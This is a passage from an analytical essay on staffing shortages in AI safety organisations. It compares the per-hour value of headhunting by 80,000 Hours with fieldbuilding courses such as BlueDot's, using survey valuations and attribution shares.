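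The shortage seems to be of people whom employers trust to supervise, a smaller group than those who would like to. Plenty of people are willing to supervise. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, and applications from mentors were growing by 50% a year. However, MATS may have had good reasons to turn many of them down, and advising a fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee.

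Żurek thinks research managers are especially hard to find, and points out that they don't have to be great researchers. Some people who now do average research could therefore do more good by managing others. Such a move adds capacity even though the person already works in the field, because they change roles and not just employers.

Otherwise, the best hires are probably experienced people from outside the field. Someone involved in METR's hiring wrote that only two or three of its staff had full-time technical safety jobs when they joined, and that METR tried not to take people from other good work. Another commenter disagreed, saying they recognised about half the staff as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. Both could be right, since many people spend years on the edge of the field before taking a job in it. A headhunter who knows these people could bring in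 experienced staff without leaving a gap at another safety organisation.

Training can help here if it is short and designed for people who already have careers. Larkin lists the Anthropic Residency, which pays established technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Security is a promising field for such training. Żurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI companies' vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills, yet very few programmes teach them.

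New laws could make the shortage worse. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that there aren't enough qualified people to audit AI companies under the strictest proposals. A Massachusetts bill would require yearly compliance audits, plus an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Illinois has already passed a lighter requirement. Auditing organisations would need many of the same people as METR, so if they hired mainly from existing testing organisations, much of the new auditing capacity would come at the expense of existing testing work.

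The evidence of a shortage is stronger for supervisors than for any other group in this section, because hiring managers, funders and fellowship staff all report one. But nobody has measured how many junior people a supervisor can take on, or how many positions stay empty because no supervisor is available.

### Policy staff

Much less is known about policy. Żurek counted 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work and guessed that several hundred fellows finish them each year. At least a few of the fellowships took fewer people than they had room for, which may mean they lacked good applicants.

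Employers seem to especially want people who understand both AI and policy, and people with political experience. In the MATS Research interviews, the main gap was knowledge of how government works. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy in practice. Much of this can't be learned from reading, so MATS Research recommends placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks.

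Location and eligibility rules narrow the choice further. A job on US policy usually requires living in or near Washington, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. A strong candidate in Warsaw may therefore be unable to fill a US government vacancy.

All this suggests recruiting people who already know government and teaching them about AI, which is probably quicker than giving a machine learning graduate ten years of political experience. There are also programmes that help technical people enter policy, such as the Longitude DC Intensive, which Larkin lists. Żurek is less sure about policy than about any other area. The most thorough public source she found dates from 2023, and there is almost no current information on what policy organisations need.

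### Operations staff and fieldbuilders

Kairos and Constellation argue that the field's greatest shortage is now of generalists, meaning people who run programmes, operations and organisations. Much of their case rests on the fact that research fellowships outnumber other programmes by about eight to one. But they also estimate that a few thousand people in the field do research and a few hundred do other work, which is roughly the same ratio. So the number of fellowships alone doesn't show that generalists are scarce. Employers' accounts of their applicants are better evidence.

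Some operations jobs are harder to fill than others. For finance, law and similar work, organisations can usually hire professionals who know nothing about AI safety. For running a fellowship or managing talent, most employers want someone who already knows the field. Senior posts such as head of operations are hardest to fill because, as Żurek puts it, the market mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors".

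Employers may overestimate how long it takes to learn about the field. One organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough in weeks and greatly improved how the organisation ran. People who have hired for senior posts disagree about whether this would work for research managers, who need to understand the research they oversee. For operations roles, it is a good reason to hire from outside the field, because a few weeks of learning about AI safety is short compared with the years it takes to become a good manager.

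Żurek believes there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety and effective altruism communities. Commenters found this astonishing and pointed to environmental groups, trade unions and religious movements, which have decades of experience in recruiting and organising people. Żurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they share no job title or professional network. A headhunter could work on that problem. A newcomer from the Sierra Club would still need time to learn which skills AI safety organisations want and who the good mentors are.

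Training can also help, because promising juniors have few ways to prove themselves. Kairos and Constellation estimate that existing programmes lead to only 5 to 10 fieldbuilding hires a year. They planned to take 15 to 30 people for three months in the summer of 2026 through a new programme, the Generator Residency. They aim for most residents who want jobs to be working full-time within a year, so it is too early to know whether the programme has worked.

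Organisations with good networks may hardly notice a shortage that holds others back. The head of one small research organisation said operations hiring wasn't among its main problems, because a personal contact had recently recommended someone suitable.

### Grantmakers

Żurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving is on track to commit $1 billion or more in 2026, which would come to about $17 million per grantmaker even if all 60 worked there. Hazell reports that funders often miss good opportunities because nobody has time to look at them.

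People disagree about who can be a grantmaker. 80,000 Hours describes grantmaking as something to move into after becoming an expert in a field. But Hazell took the job straight after graduate school, and Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving thinks even junior grantmakers can help develop its strategy for technical grants. A grantmaker who spoke to Żurek argued that taking a senior person away from research or policy is usually not worth the loss to those fields, and that experienced outsiders don't always do well in the job. That grantmaker had also started young, which may have influenced their view.

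If this is right, the best approach is to find able people early in their careers and train them on the job. There are too few jobs to justify a large training programme, but a single good hire could have a very large effect. Growth may also be limited by how fast teams can take people on. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 to 10 grantmakers in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled. As a result, many of the people who would train new staff are new themselves.

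There is good evidence that grantmakers are overstretched, though most of it comes from grantmakers themselves. The evidence on what makes someone good at grantmaking is poor.

### Founders

Founding an organisation creates jobs that might not otherwise exist, so a good founder can ease the shortage of posts for everyone else. Kidd argues that the field undervalues founders because researchers get more status, pay and attention.

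Żurek found no solid evidence that founders are scarce. She guessed that a few dozen organisations start each year, fewer survive, and perhaps only a handful have much impact. No incubator she knew of had reported a lack of promising founders. The field could just as well have enough potential founders but too little support for them.

Commenters on *AI safety undervalues founders* mostly wanted good founders, but several doubted that encouraging more people to try would produce them. One said founders constantly have to make hard judgements with little feedback and no mentor to defer to. The same commenter struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another asked whether anyone at Apollo Research had met that standard when it began. A third saw little value in starting a fifth organisation to do what four already do.

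This suggests looking for founders among people who have worked in AI safety for a few years, and pairing them with experienced managers from outside the field. When a good researcher becomes a founder, the field loses their research but may gain ten jobs. Introductory courses can produce founders only indirectly and after a long delay.

### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

AI safety employers complain of a shortage of people even when they have many applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job running special projects.

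Roles outside research may be hard to fill simply because very few applicants are suitable. Kairos and Constellation report that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified people, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements of general competence, commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. If a fifth of applicants meet each requirement, independently of the others, 300 applications yield about two suitable people (300 × 0.2³ = 2.4).

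Employers also compete for the same people. Suppose ten organisations are each filling one post, and each finds three suitable candidates among hundreds of applicants. If these are 30 different people, every post can be filled. If they are the same six people, each may get several offers, and at least four posts will stay empty. An employer looking only at its own applicants would see no difference between the two cases.

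The opposing view is that employers create much of the shortage themselves. Experienced professionals who tried to enter the field in 2026 described very cautious hiring. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Some organisations said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to advance, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of five. Another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

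Cautious hiring is harder to justify if time is short. Suppose an employer turns down an acceptable candidate and finds a better one eight months later. If only the next three years of work matter, the better candidate has 28 months to contribute instead of 36, and must be about 29% more productive to get as much done. If the next ten years matter, the better candidate only needs to be about 7% more productive.

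MATS Research found that employers were so selective mainly because they lacked people to supervise a weak hire, who would use up the little supervision time they had. At some larger organisations, internal headcount limits prevented hiring even when teams had room for more people.

I think both explanations are partly right. Junior research jobs have many able applicants but too few supervisors, so lowering hiring standards wouldn't create many more useful jobs. Suitable people for senior operations jobs do seem rare, but employers probably make them look rarer by insisting on knowledge of AI safety that a good manager could soon learn.

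### How the two routes depend on each other

When hiring, employers in the MATS Research interviews trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a colleague's, more than degrees, interviews or even publications. A fellowship therefore produces skills and also information about the fellows that recruiters can use for years afterwards. The interviewees wanted mentors to provide more of this information through standard evaluations of judgement, speed, communication and independence. Some also proposed four-week work trials, which would test four or five times as many people but produce less research.

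Anthropic uses its own fellowship in a similar way, and more than 40% of the first cohort later joined the company full-time. Outside headhunters also rely on programmes, because many of the people employers hire aren't in their databases.

Fieldbuilders depend on recruiters just as much. Recruiting a good head of operations can make it possible to hire several more researchers. In the example at the start of this section, recruiting one research manager created jobs for eight waiting juniors. The manager was so valuable only because fieldbuilders had already trained those juniors, who couldn't use their training until a recruiter found the manager.

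Graduates can also create vacancies. Pivotal Research's 129 alumni include the founders of three organisations, one of which, Catalyze Impact, helps others start AI safety organisations. MATS reports that 10% of those who took part before 2025 founded one. At that rate, 100 graduates would include 10 founders. If they worked in pairs and each organisation grew to 20 people, they would create 100 jobs, one for each graduate. Most new organisations won't grow that large, but a programme with a few successful founders could create more jobs than its graduates fill.

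### Measuring scarcity directly

Employers could replace much of this guesswork with a few numbers from their own records:

- how long each post took to fill
- how many searches ended without a hire
- how many applicants the employer would have been happy to hire
- how many offers candidates turned down, and what they did instead

The time it takes to fill a post can be a misleading measure of shortage, because a slow hiring process and a lack of candidates both lengthen it. To tell these apart, employers would need to record how long they waited for a suitable applicant and how long they then took to decide. A post that had three good applicants in the first week but took eight months to fill is evidence of slow hiring. Declined offers would show whether employers are competing for the same few people.

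80,000 Hours is well placed to start because it has run hundreds of searches and could report how many failed for each type of job. Asking the same questions every year would also show whether employers can predict their own needs. When a reader asked how accurate the forecasts in MATS's 2024 report on hiring had been, Teichman said nobody had formally checked, but they seemed to be pointing in the right direction.

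## Results per hour of work: a worked comparison

Until employers publish records like these, anyone comparing the two routes has to combine rough figures from different places. The same formula works for both:

value per hour = successes × share caused by the work × additional value of each ÷ staff hours

A success in headhunting is a placement, and a success for a course is a graduate in a full-time AI safety job. For the course, the share caused by the work is its attribution share.

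No organisation appears to have published such a calculation for AI safety, and the one below is only an illustration. It uses the number of successes from 80,000 Hours and the dollar values from the 2024 survey of effective altruism leaders, who weren't thinking about headhunters or online courses when they answered.

### Headhunting

80,000 Hours reported 491 searches and 24 placements. At 2 to 5 hours each, the searches took 982 to 2,455 hours, or 41 to 102 hours per placement. 80,000 Hours counted only placements in which the search had made some difference, so the calculation credits headhunting with all 24. This favors headhunting, since the difference may sometimes have been small.

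| What the employer would have done without the search | Value of a junior hire | Value per hour of searching |
|---|---|---|
| Hired its second choice | $88,737 | $870 to $2,170 |
| Left the post empty | $272,222 | $2,660 to $6,650 |

Even the lowest figure is far more than the cost of an hour of a headhunter's time. 80,000 Hours offers new headhunters in San Francisco $136,000 to $176,000 a year, or roughly $75 to $100 an hour.

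The true value probably lies between the two rows. 80,000 Hours argues that the second choice for an AI safety job is often much weaker than the first, but there is hardly any data to check this. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, found that none of the 17 programmes in the audit had published anything on whether employers could have hired someone equally good.

### Fieldbuilding

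For fieldbuilding, the number of successes comes from 80,000 Hours' estimate for BlueDot. BlueDot's courses reached 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom have careers in AI safety. If the courses caused 10% of those careers, BlueDot's team of seven has added about 100 people to the field.

Seven people working 1,800 hours a year for five years put in 63,000 hours, or 630 hours per added career. The surveyed leaders valued a new junior person at $2,037,500 on average, or about $3,230 per hour of work.

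On these figures, fieldbuilding beats headhunting if employers would otherwise have hired their second choice. If the posts would otherwise have stayed empty, which does better depends on how long the searches took.

The figure of nearly 1,000 alumni should be checked because it is very large compared with the field. An interview with BlueDot Impact's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, which BlueDot published in October 2026, puts the number of people working full-time on making AI go well at two to three thousand. BlueDot's alumni would then make up between a third and a half of the field. This is possible, since its courses are a common first step and some people take them when they already have a job. But a course that so many people take is likely to include many who would have joined the field anyway.

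BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of the people it has trained have found impactful roles. It has trained about 10,000 people, so that would be 2,500 roles, about as many as the whole AI safety field has. Either "impactful roles" must include many jobs outside AI safety, or the 25% must describe only some courses. The formula should count only roles in AI safety.

### How large the attribution share has to be

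The 10% is the least certain number in the BlueDot estimate, so it helps to ask how low it could go before headhunting came out ahead. With 1,000 alumni in jobs and 63,000 staff hours, each percentage point of attribution share is worth about $323 per hour. The break-even shares are:

| Headhunting result to match | Value per hour | Break-even share | Break-even share if half of each entrant's value is displaced |
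|---|---|---|---|
| Second choice available, 5-hour searches | $870 | 3% | 5% |
| Second choice available, 2-hour searches | $2,170 | 7% | 13% |
| Post would stay empty, 5-hour searches | $2,660 | 8% | 16% |
| Post would stay empty, 2-hour searches | $6,650 | 21% | 41% |

With half of each newcomer's value displaced, the course has to cause twice as many careers to achieve the same result. (The shares double exactly before rounding.)

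BlueDot Impact's review of its 2022 course gives an attribution share of 19%, or 20 out of 105 newcomers. The 105 excludes people who already worked in AI safety when they enrolled, but the 1,000 alumni may include some. Adding the 18 such people from 2022 makes the comparison fairer and lowers the share to 16%, or 20 out of 123. If only 12 of the 20 needed the course, the share is 10%.

At 16%, the course produces more per hour than headhunting in every row except the last if nobody is displaced. If half of each newcomer's value is displaced, the course still produces more where employers had a second choice. Where the post would have stayed empty, the two are roughly equal if searches took five hours, and headhunting produces more if they took two hours. At 10%, with half the value displaced, the course exceeds only the lowest headhunting figure.

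The 2022 share may also be too high for later students. Far more people have heard about AI risk since then, so more of these students would probably have entered the field without BlueDot. But BlueDot says its courses are now much better, and a better course might change more people's plans.

### Why the ratio matters more than the dollars

The survey's weaknesses matter less for comparing the two routes than they seem to. If every dollar value were ten times too high, correcting them would divide both results by ten, and the same route would still have the higher result.

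Fieldbuilding achieves more per hour than direct recruiting if the ratio of a new person's value to a better hire's is higher than the ratio of the hours they take. An added career takes 630 hours, 6 to 15 times as long as a placement. On average, respondents valued a new junior person at 23 times the runner-up gap, so fieldbuilding achieves more per hour on that comparison. But a new person was worth only 7.5 times as much as filling an empty post, so when the alternative is an empty post, direct recruiting achieves more over most of the 6-to-15 range.

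Rethink Priorities also calculated ratios for each respondent, which a few very high answers affect less than they affect the averages. The typical respondent thought a new person's lifetime value to the community was about five times the value to the employer of filling the post. At that ratio, headhunting achieves more per hour whenever the post would have stayed empty, even if searches take five hours. Since filling a junior post was typically worth about five times the runner-up gap, a new person is worth about 25 times the gap, close to the 23 from the averages.

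A few extreme answers therefore don't explain fieldbuilding's advantage over recruiting someone better than a decent second choice, though they may well explain its advantage over filling empty posts.

AI safety employers could have different ratios. If a testing organisation needs an engineer to run its systems and its second choice could do only half the job, the runner-up gap is half the value of filling the post rather than a third. Relative to everything else, an hour of headhunting would then be worth about 50% more than in the first row of the headhunting table.

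### Placements that bring in someone new

The calculation values a headhunted engineer at $88,737 and a course graduate at over $2 million, even though they might end up doing the same job. The values differ because the calculation treats every placement as a better match between a job and someone already available, and every course success as a new person in the field.

Some headhunted people are new to the field as well. If a search persuades an engineer to leave a bank for an AI safety organisation, and she would never have considered it otherwise, she is as much an addition as any graduate. Suppose 3 of the 24 placements were like this and the other 21 were worth only the runner-up gap. The total value would be:

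3 × $2,037,500 + 21 × $88,737 ≈ $8 million

That is about $3,250 per hour over 2,455 hours, slightly more than BlueDot's figure. If each search took only two hours, one new person among the 24 would be enough to match it.

The most important gap in the data is therefore probably how many of the 24 were new to the field. Headhunting could also look worse if many of them left other safety organisations.

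### Which hours to count

Headhunting takes more work than the searches alone. However, counting 2 to 5 hours for each of the 491 searches is too much, because 80,000 Hours automated many of them from April 2025. If 274 searches took 2 to 5 hours each and the other 217 took five minutes each, each placement took 24 to 58 hours of search time, and headhunting was worth $1,530 to $3,760 per hour at the runner-up gap. This assumes that the five-minute searches needed no further work, but staff still checked some of the resulting lists by hand.

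The job advertisements from 2026 show that searches are only part of the work. A headhunter typically works on five or more searches a week, at 2 to 5 hours each. Five searches take 10 to 25 hours, which leaves a good part of the week for building relationships with managers and improving the process. 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Product Specialist* (2026) describes a role that includes some searches but consists mostly of testing scoring guides and AI models, analysing feedback and interviewing hiring managers. 80,000 Hours also wanted a full-time person to expand the candidate database and improve its records.

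Suppose 80,000 Hours fills all four advertised posts, and the two people the headhunters would report to also work full-time on headhunting. Together, the six would work 2,700 hours a quarter. At the pace of spring 2026, with 187 searches and about 7 placements per 100, they would make 13 placements, or one for every 210 hours. The value falls to about $430 per hour at the runner-up gap and $1,310 for posts that would have stayed empty. These estimates are probably too low, because a larger team would run more searches and a better database would help for years.

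Hiring managers also put in time. They had at least 2,000 contacts with candidates that quarter, or about 150 per placement. If each contact takes ten minutes and one in five leads to a half-hour conversation, managers spend about 40 hours per placement before any formal interviews. They might have spent much of that time on other applicants anyway, but some of these managers are the senior researchers whose time the field can least spare.

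BlueDot's staff hours are just as uncertain. BlueDot Impact's *Work with us* lists a team of seven, and was written when the organisation had just raised $25 million and planned to expand in 2026. An earlier BlueDot post describes a team of five. If five people produced the same 100 careers over four years, each career took 360 staff hours and the result rises to about $5,660 per hour. *About us* now lists a team of 20, but many joined too recently to have had much effect on where alumni work.

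The 2022 course allows a more direct check. Two people spent two weeks assessing applications, and one worked full-time for three months on logistics. That is about 600 hours for up to 20 added careers, or 30 hours each, which would make the course more productive per hour than almost any search. But that total excludes the time spent designing the curriculum and leading discussion groups. If the 342 students met in groups of seven, and leading a group took 25 hours, the discussion leaders would have added about 1,200 hours. Each career would then have taken about 90 hours, similar to a placement at five hours per search.

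This is far below 630 hours, partly because the larger number covers everything BlueDot's staff did over five years, including fundraising, building software and running biosecurity courses. The larger number also uses a lower attribution share. The first students were unusually promising too, since 36% of them were working in the field two years later, compared with about 14% of everyone BlueDot has reached, though many recent students haven't had time to change jobs.

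Students' own time makes the biggest difference. Each course now takes 25 to 40 hours, so 7,000 students would spend 175,000 to 280,000 hours, several times as much as the staff. Some alternative ways of counting give:

| Hours counted | Hours per success | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Headhunting, valued at the runner-up gap** | | |
| 2 to 5 hours for every search | 41 to 102 | $870 to $2,170 |
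| Five minutes for automated searches | 24 to 58 | $1,530 to $3,760 |
| All the hours of a six-person team | 210 | $430 |
| **BlueDot's courses, at a 10% attribution share** | | |
| Seven staff for five years | 630 | $3,230 |
| Five staff for four years | 360 | $5,660 |
| Seven staff for five years, plus students' time | 2,380 to 3,430 | $590 to $860 |

If an hour of a student's time counts as much as an hour of a staff member's, fieldbuilding no longer has a clear lead. Counting student hours at a tenth of the staff rate seems more reasonable, because most students take the course part-time and learn something useful even if they never change careers. This gives $2,240 to $2,530 per hour. Headhunted candidates also spend time on interviews, but there are far fewer of them.

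Rejected applicants to a selective fellowship can use up more time than the course's students do. If a fellowship accepts 3% of applicants and each application takes five hours, rejected applicants spend about 160 hours for every person who gets in. Mentors spend fewer hours, but their time is much scarcer. Many BlueDot alumni also did a fellowship before they got a job, so BlueDot's staff hours are only part of the work behind their careers. If such a career needed both programmes and they share the credit equally, BlueDot's result for that career is halved.

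Measuring value by the hour also favours programmes that spend money instead of time. BlueDot Impact has awarded $12.6 million in grants, some of which pay people $20,000 to $200,000 to leave their jobs and move into the field. A grant like this may take only a few days of staff time, so it can look excellent per hour even when it looks ordinary per dollar.

### Senior hires

Everything so far concerns junior people. The survey's values for senior ones are four to five times as high, which raises both results:

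| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Headhunting, second choice available | $870 to $2,170 per hour | $4,450 to $11,130 per hour |
| Headhunting, post would stay empty | $2,660 to $6,650 per hour | $14,180 to $35,440 per hour |
| BlueDot's courses | $3,230 per hour | $11,600 per hour |

An introductory course mostly produces junior people, so comparing results within the senior column would be misleading. The more realistic choice is between finding a senior person for a vacancy and training newcomers. At the same number of hours per placement, a senior search produces more than the $3,230 from BlueDot's junior entrants, even when the employer has a second choice.

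Senior searches probably take longer and fail more often, and 80,000 Hours hasn't said how many of its 24 placements were senior. But there is a lot of room. A headhunter can spend this long on each placement, including failed searches, before the result falls below $3,230 per hour:

| | Second choice available | Post would stay empty |
|---|---|---|
| Junior post | 27 hours | 84 hours |
| Senior post | 141 hours | 448 hours |

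A headhunter could therefore spend almost three months finding a head of operations whom an organisation couldn't otherwise hire, and still do as well as BlueDot's average. For a junior post with a decent second-choice candidate, the limit would be 27 hours, and 80,000 Hours needed longer than that on the basic calculation.

### If only the next three years matter

Now suppose that only work in the next three years counts. A placement that starts now keeps all its value, but a newcomer who trains for a year contributes for only two.

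The leaders didn't say how long a career they meant. If they meant 30 years and every year is worth the same, two years are worth about $136,000, and BlueDot's result falls from $3,230 to about $220 per hour. If they meant ten years, it falls to about $650. Both results are below the lowest figure for headhunting. To match that figure in the 30-year case, the courses would have to cause 40% of their alumni's careers.

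Counting acceleration narrows the gap. At a 10% attribution share, 900 of the 1,000 alumni would have entered the field anyway. If BlueDot led half of them to start three months earlier, the field gained about 110 years of work from them, on top of the 200 years from the 100 added people. This raises the $650 to about $1,010, which is within headhunting's range.

People could reasonably reject the assumption that each year is worth the same. If the leaders already expected most of a person's value to come soon, a three-year limit reduces their $2 million by much less. But the reduction would have to be less than three quarters for BlueDot's courses to stay above even the lowest headhunting figure.

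### What the next hour adds

A donor or job seeker needs to know what another hour of work would achieve, which can be very different from the average. Suppose BlueDot's seven staff added 100 careers over five years, and an eighth person would have raised the total to 105. The average would have fallen only slightly, from 14 careers per person to 13. But the eighth person would have taken 1,800 hours per added career, so their time would have been worth about $1,130 per hour, compared with an average of $3,230 for the original seven.

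80,000 Hours saw something similar in its own outreach. It spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and the results on average met or exceeded its expectations. But a closer analysis in 2025 suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising people cheaply enough, and it cut its annual marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million. More money could still reach more people, but fewer of them were the people it most wanted.

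An additional course can take little staff time, though. BlueDot has automated much of the administration, so running a course's logistics now takes about a fifth of one person's time. If good applicants are waiting, adding another group takes little staff time beyond the discussion leader's hours. If BlueDot has to lower its standards to fill the group, the same hours lead to fewer careers. BlueDot plans to grow from 20 people to 50 within a year, so its past average is an especially weak guide to what new staff will achieve. Many of them may run in-person programmes or give grants, which work differently from the courses.

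Headhunting showed no obvious sign of diminishing returns in the first half of 2026. 80,000 Hours ran 51% more searches in the second quarter than in the first, and managers contacted 2.7 times as many candidates, so contacts per search rose by almost 80%. But more contacts don't necessarily lead to more hires, and a new headhunter would presumably take on the requests that 80,000 Hours now considers least important. Two searches for similar jobs may also turn up the same people, in which case the second adds less than the first.

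An additional hour of headhunting may be most valuable when spent adding good candidates to the database, because this could improve hundreds of later searches. BlueDot Impact already works with recruiters at partner organisations to identify promising alumni for their vacancies, so an hour spent on its courses can also make an hour of headhunting more valuable.

### Choosing between them

A person's contacts and skills can easily matter more than the difference between the averages. For example, an engineer who has run large computing systems for ten years and knows a hiring manager at a testing organisation could spend an hour introducing the manager to a former colleague. To match BlueDot's average of $3,230 per hour, the introduction would need a 3.6% chance of leading to a hire if the manager already has a decent second choice, or a 1.2% chance if the post would otherwise stay empty.

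She may know five people for whom the chance is well above that, and she should write to them first. After that her advantage shrinks, because she would be searching among strangers like any other headhunter. Five good introductions are therefore enough reason to spend a day on direct placement, but not necessarily enough to make a career of it.

A teacher who explains difficult ideas well but knows nobody in AI safety would probably do more good by leading a discussion group than by recruiting. A hiring manager has little reason to trust his list of names. 80,000 Hours doesn't require recruiting experience for its headhunting jobs, but it wants people who can quickly judge a candidate's fit from a CV, know some of the employers well and use AI models competently. It also values existing networks in the field. BlueDot and SPAR sometimes recruit people to lead discussion groups.

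People who are organised and adaptable could suit either route. Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's effective altruism group before joining 80,000 Hours, advises, "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding." Headhunting needs many of the same strengths, so the advice is more useful for choosing between fieldbuilding and research than between fieldbuilding and headhunting.

Anyone considering a job in either route should also ask who would do it otherwise. Suppose a fieldbuilding job produces $3,230 per hour and the runner-up would have achieved 80% as much. Taking the job adds about $650 per hour, plus the value of whatever the runner-up does instead. A headhunting job that produces $870 per hour would be the better choice if nobody else suitable had applied.

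Some fieldbuilding jobs attract few good applicants. IAPS received thousands of applications for its policy fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people who wanted to help run it. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship supports organisers of university AI safety groups. Their experience would suit fieldbuilding, but most participants have gone on to pursue research. An able organiser may therefore be much harder to replace than a researcher of similar ability.

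You can try both routes before leaving a job. To test fieldbuilding, you could lead one discussion group and ask its members a few months later what they did differently. To test direct placement, you could ask a hiring manager about a vacancy that has been open for a long time, then suggest five people who haven't applied. Within a few weeks you'll know how many of them the manager wanted to interview, and whether you could easily think of five more.
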